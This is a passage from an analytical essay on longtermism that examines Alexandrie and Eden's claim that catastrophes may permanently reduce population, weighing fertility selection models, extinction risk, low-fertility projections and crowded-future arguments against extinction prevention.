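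Partial replacement raises the cost only modestly, because most of the money goes on capital. If parents avoid half a birth for each child saved, the donor must save two children to add one person. That costs $10,000 in bed nets and $40,000 in capital, or $50,000 instead of $45,000. At 0.8 births avoided per child saved, the cost is $65,000. But if parents avoid one birth for every child saved, nets add no one, however much the donor spends. The package therefore works only in places where families don't fully adjust, and Roodman expects the last of these places to move towards smaller, planned families.

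These studies cover a generation or so, whereas the calculation needs the increase to last as long as humanity does. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a way to think about such permanent gains. He writes the value of the future as v̄τ, where v̄ is its average value per year and τ is its length in years. An *enhancement* multiplies value at every moment by a factor γᵥ, so it adds

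(γᵥ − 1)v̄τ

A measure that multiplies the probability of surviving a near-term existential risk by γₚ adds, in expectation,

(γₚ − 1)v̄τ

For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% gives γₚ = 1.0125, which is worth as much as making every future year 1.25% better. The formulas match, so only the size of the factor matters. Ord counts a proportional increase in population at every time as an enhancement on theories that value additional people, so he agrees in principle with Alexandrie and Eden that a permanently larger population could compete with extinction prevention.

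But Ord requires an enhancement to be "truly contingent", meaning that the improvement would never have happened otherwise, and the bed-net package may not meet this condition. He thinks the condition is hard for many proposed enhancements to meet, but much easier for reducing existential risk, because the loss it prevents is irreversible. For population, the condition means that Recovery must be false. If future governments aim for a particular population, or if natural resources eventually limit it, the descendants of the people saved will replace other people who would have lived.

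The gain doesn't have to be certain to last. Suppose the extra population has some chance of lasting as long as humanity and otherwise disappears after a few centuries. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the package still beats biosecurity if that chance is above 1 in 1,500. With Ord's 3% pandemic risk, the chance has to be above about 43%. That is much harder to defend, because a model of family decisions would have to hold for the rest of human history.

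### More land and more galaxies

If natural resources do limit population in the long run, bed nets don't have a lasting effect, but protecting or expanding those resources does. In Alexandrie and Eden's example, if arable land limits population, permanently destroying 1% of it lowers population by 1% both soon and in the far future, so preventing the damage has a ratio of 1. If land becomes the limit only in the far future, the damage takes few current lives and the ratio could be far higher. But short-sighted governments might then spend nothing on preventing it, in which case the ratio is only an upper bound.

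Alexandrie and Eden's most extreme example is settling other galaxies. The universe is expanding ever faster, so some galaxies that we could reach today will be out of reach next year. They cite Ord's estimate that we permanently lose 2 × 10⁻⁸ % of the reachable universe with each year of delay. If population eventually fills whatever space it can reach, starting a year earlier makes the far future larger by 2 parts in 10 billion. This increase passes Ord's test, since no later effort can bring the lost galaxies back within reach.

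Starting intergalactic settlement a year earlier is worth only as much as cutting the probability of extinction by 2 in 10 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of pandemic risk, about $110 million spent on biosecurity would achieve that cut. If the risk is 3%, it would take only about $170,000. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that earlier work has generally found extinction prevention much more cost-effective than faster space settlement. Faster settlement would be more cost-effective only if someone could bring it forward by a year for less than these amounts.

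## Longtermist replies: would population return to its limit in the long run?

Natural resources don't limit the world's population today, but Alexandrie and Eden mention two ways resources could limit it again. Evolution could favour people who have more children, or artificial intelligence could lead to rapid growth in machine labour, which would eventually run short of energy or land. Alexandrie and Eden accept that in either case, population would recover from a catastrophe.

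### Selection for large families

People differ in how many children they want, and children tend to resemble their parents in this, whether through genes or upbringing. People who want large families therefore make up a growing share of each generation, however few they are at first. If a group of one million grew by 20% per generation, it would reach 8 billion in about 50 generations, or 1,200 years. Only a shortage of resources, or some rule against large families, could then stop its growth. A catastrophe that killed half the group at the start would delay this growth by less than a century.

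Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this idea into a population forecast. The United Nations assumes that birth rates in rich countries settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead let the average number of children per woman, f, change in each five-year period by

(h²/g)(θ − f)

Here h² is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genes, g is the number of five-year periods in a generation, and θ is the average size of the family a child grows up in. If one woman has four children and another has none, the average is two children per woman, but every child comes from a family of four. With the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page use, θ is always one child higher than f. They set h² at 0.3, the middle of the range in studies of twins and families, so fertility rises by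 0.3 children per generation. A country with 1.5 children per woman would be back at replacement in about 60 years. They forecast a population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN's assumption.

So far birth rates have fallen instead. The average in the 115 richest countries is now 1.5 children per woman, according to the economists Geruso and Spears. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, had taken a then-recent rise in rich countries' birth rates as the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. A few decades of decline can't refute an argument about hundreds of generations, but they suggest that selection is currently much weaker than whatever is pushing birth rates down.

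The link between parents' and children's family sizes may get stronger. Using data from 40 developing countries, Vogl found in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* that this link breaks down when fertility starts to fall and strengthens again as fertility keeps falling. The effect on the birth rate is still small, though. Where women have fewer than three children on average, Vogl estimates that differences between families raise fertility by about 4%, which would turn 1.5 children per woman into 1.56.

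### Can a population shrink despite selection?

When Alexandrie presented the paper on a forum in 2023, a reader complained that it mentions evolutionary pressure but never addresses it. The reader argued that selection for higher fertility would be enormous over hundreds of generations, and that population could stay far below what the Earth can support only if something prevented people from having children. The reader saw little reason to trust the other fertility models for periods of 100,000 years or more.

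Alexandrie, speaking only for himself, called this a very important point and gave two answers. One was a model from Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. In the model, some women have more than one daughter on average and others have fewer than one. Daughters usually take after their mothers, but not always. In the simplest version, children of low-fertility mothers never switch, and the population eventually shrinks if

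p × F < 1

where F is the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has and p is the chance that each daughter becomes a high-fertility adult. If she has 1.2 daughters but only 80% of them follow her example, she leaves 0.96 high-fertility daughters, which is too few to replace her.

Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters move both ways between a high-fertility and a low-fertility group. High-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom stay in the group. Low-fertility women have an average of 0.33, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. High-fertility women end up as about three quarters of the population, yet it still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. A small change reverses this result: if high-fertility women had 1.25 daughters, the population would grow by 2.6% per generation. The model therefore shows that selection doesn't guarantee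 growth, which is all that Arenberg and colleagues claim for it, but it doesn't show that decline is likely.

Their evidence makes decline more plausible. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, which together account for about 60% of the world's births, younger generations of women had fewer children by age 30 than older ones. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and type of settlement, and found the same pattern in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about 20% among both religious and non-religious women between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

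Much depends on how far fertility falls in these groups. A group with six children per woman grows if it keeps just over a third of its daughters, whereas a group with 2.5 has to keep more than four fifths. But a single group that keeps enough of its daughters to grow is enough to reverse the decline eventually, and selection would also favour groups that are good at keeping their children. In an earlier model by Kolk and colleagues, population goes on shrinking only if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing, which is plausible for two or three centuries but much less so for a thousand.

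### Background risk

Alexandrie's other answer was that humanity may not last long enough for selection to matter. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving another 100,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. There would then be little point in asking which fertility model holds beyond that time.

But selection may take much less time than that. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears cite a simulation in which a small group with very high fertility takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. The table shows the long-term value ratio of a smaller catastrophe, assuming that its full proportional loss lasts until selection removes it and that population would otherwise have been constant.

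| Time until recovery | Ratio at 1% extinction risk per century | Ratio at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 700 years | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 5,000 years (200 generations) | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 years | nearly 1 | 0.6 |

Even with a 1% risk, preventing extinction is still clearly more cost-effective if selection acts within "hundreds of generations", as the reader expected. Alexandrie's answer works only against the reader's larger figure of 100,000 years.

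The answer also creates a problem for the paper because, if it is right, P1 fails, and Alexandrie and Eden grant P1. With a 1% risk per century, humanity can expect to last only about another 100 centuries. At today's population, that comes to roughly 10¹² lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) gives the same figure for an Earthbound humanity at this level of risk. Alexandrie and Eden used 10²⁴ in their bed-net calculation. Most lives would still be in the future, but the stakes would no longer be astronomical. The asteroid defence that cost $400 per life with 10¹⁴ expected people would cost $40,000 per life with 10¹², about ten times as much as saving a life with bed nets. The long-run argument would therefore be in doubt whether or not population recovers.

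The risk also might not stay at 1% per century. Longtermists often suppose that it is high now and will soon fall to a permanently low level, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to one in a million per century. If it does, humanity can expect to last a million centuries, so this scenario adds 100,000 centuries to the expected length of the future. The 90% chance that the risk stays at 1% adds only 90 centuries. Even a small probability of such a drop therefore makes the expected future astronomically long again, and almost all of that expected length comes from a scenario with plenty of time for selection.

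### How far low fertility can be projected

Thorstad uses population dynamics to challenge estimates of how many people will live in the future, whereas Alexandrie and Eden use them to challenge Recovery. He argues that longtermists calculate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold and then assume that about that many will live, although most demographers expect population to peak this century and then decline.

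He relies partly on a draft by Geruso and Spears, later published as a chapter in the same 2025 volume as Alexandrie and Eden's. They calculate what would happen if the world followed the UN's projection until 2100 and then settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to under 10 million by 2445, and fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. With 1.8 children per woman, births would fall below 10 million in 2660. If only 30 billion more people were ever born, the asteroid defence would cost about $1 million per life.

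Geruso and Spears argue that nothing pulls fertility back to two, though they don't predict that it will stay at 1.66. In 27 countries with good records, women's lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 children since the generation born in 1950, and it hasn't risen above 2 again in any of them. They also cite a forecast by the demographers Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of below-replacement fertility worldwide until 2300.

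The record of 27 cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same changes in wealth, education and contraception reached all these countries at about the same time. It also covers only a few decades of births, and a forecast to 2300 covers only a small part of the future that the long-run argument concerns. Readers of the draft objected that people used to a shrinking population might develop quite different attitudes to children, and that cheap childcare or artificial wombs could change how many people have children. Thorstad doubts the point about technology, because birth rates were falling while washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours arrived. This is a fair reply to someone who expects new household appliances to raise birth rates, but a weaker one to the suggestion that people other than the parents, or machines, might bring up most children.

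Selection could still reverse a long decline. In the 1.66 projection, births halve about once a century after 2345. If that continued until 2700, there would still be about 1.7 million births a year, enough for a population of well over 100 million. Geruso and Spears worry that a population that had shrunk so far might be less able to survive a disaster or keep up technical progress. In that case, a decline of only a few centuries could do permanent damage, even if birth rates recovered afterwards.

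Machines might prevent that damage by taking over the research. Machine labour could also bring back resource limits without any change in human birth rates, and if digital minds counted as people, population might grow until energy ran short. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his estimates because it is uncertain whether they are possible, likely or valuable, and because their numbers may change quite differently from ours. Geruso and Spears allow that digital minds may do "the living and feeling that matters" in the distant future, but doubt that anyone should count on this happening before the number of scientists has fallen too far.

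### Crowded futures

Alexandrie and Eden mention a further reply in a footnote. Even if a Malthusian future is unlikely, it may contain so many people that it accounts for most of the expected value. The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that resources will limit population and that 1,000 times as many people will live in that case as otherwise. The expected number of lives is then

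0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9

and the crowded future supplies 99% of it. Now suppose a war kills half of humanity. In the crowded future, population recovers and almost nothing is lost, whereas in the other future half of all lives are lost. The expected loss is 0.45 out of 100.9, or about 0.45%. Dividing this by the 50% of current lives lost gives a ratio of about 0.01, so preventing extinction is about 100 times as cost-effective as preventing the war. With a 1% chance of the crowded future instead of 10%, the ratio would still be only 0.09.

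It is hard to accept Astronomical stakes and reject this reasoning, because longtermists reach their enormous estimates the same way, by letting unlikely but very large futures dominate the average. If Alexandrie and Eden accept Astronomical stakes, they have to explain why this reasoning is different. Their doubts about the Malthusian model don't help much, since the reply requires only a modest probability that the model will be right one day.

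The argument also depends on the war leaving the chance of reaching the crowded future unchanged. If the war lowered that chance from 10% to 9%, the ratio would rise from 0.01 to 0.2. If it lowered the chance to 5%, the ratio would be 1 again, and preventing the war would be as cost-effective as preventing extinction. So when crowded futures dominate, the number of descendants the survivors have matters less than whether they still settle space or build whatever else would support so many people, which the paper's fertility models can't determine.

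Alexandrie and Eden can also answer that permanently enlarging the supply of a natural resource can still score 1 in a crowded future, but only if that resource is the one limiting population at that time. Protecting 1% of the Earth's farmland would do very little for a civilisation spread over thousands of planets. The best candidates would be measures that secure more of space, but it is hardest to show that a donor's money would achieve anything there.

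Even if resources eventually limit population on every settled planet, the future is also worth less if people take a long time to fill it. Thorstad shows this with a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In the model, humanity starts to settle the stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending to prevent extinction then beats spending on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumes that settlers need a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to the next star, about five light-years away. This makes expansion about 20 times slower, and the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century for preventing extinction to remain the better use of money.

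### Collapse as an existential catastrophe

Longtermists can also concede that population might never recover, but reply that they already want to prevent such a collapse. Ord uses "existential risk" to cover unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. On this view, Alexandrie and Eden have found a reason to worry about more kinds of existential catastrophe, not an alternative to reducing existential risk.

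This works for some of their cases but not others. As a rough threshold, suppose that a catastrophe is existential if it leaves at most a tenth of the future's value. Parfit's 99% war would then be an existential catastrophe if population never recovered, since only 1% of future lives would remain. A war that permanently halved population would not be one, nor would the 35% shock in the Barro-Becker calibration, which leaves about 16%. Alexandrie and Eden think these mid-sized catastrophes might be at least as important to prevent as extinction. To include them, longtermists would have to count the permanent loss of half the future as existential, which would make existential risk reduction a much broader cause than the one the long-run argument was meant to support.

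In a 2025 forum essay on "irrecoverable collapse", a reader of *Essays on Longtermism* drew a different lesson from the chapters by Alexandrie and Eden and by Geruso and Spears. Such a collapse would leave population, science, technology and industry permanently below their earlier level. If it eliminated 99.9% of future lives, it would be almost as bad as extinction. The reader thinks it may also be more likely, because asteroids, pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone. But that depends on how often survivors fail to recover. If catastrophes that kill nearly everyone are 20 times as likely as extinction, irrecoverable collapse is more likely than extinction only if survivors fail to recover more than 5% of the time. The reader doesn't estimate this rate, and acknowledges that preventing collapse and preventing extinction may look much the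 same in practice.

It does point out a difficulty that the selection argument omits, which is that industrial society grew up on easily reached coal and oil, and much of that supply would be gone. The author suggests research into archives that people with little technology could still understand centuries later. Selection might return the population to its limit within a few thousand years, but that limit would depend on the survivors' technology. If they never rebuilt industry, it might be about a billion, the world's population around 1800. That is an eighth of today's population, just above the one-tenth threshold, but a negligible fraction of the population if humanity would otherwise have settled the galaxy.
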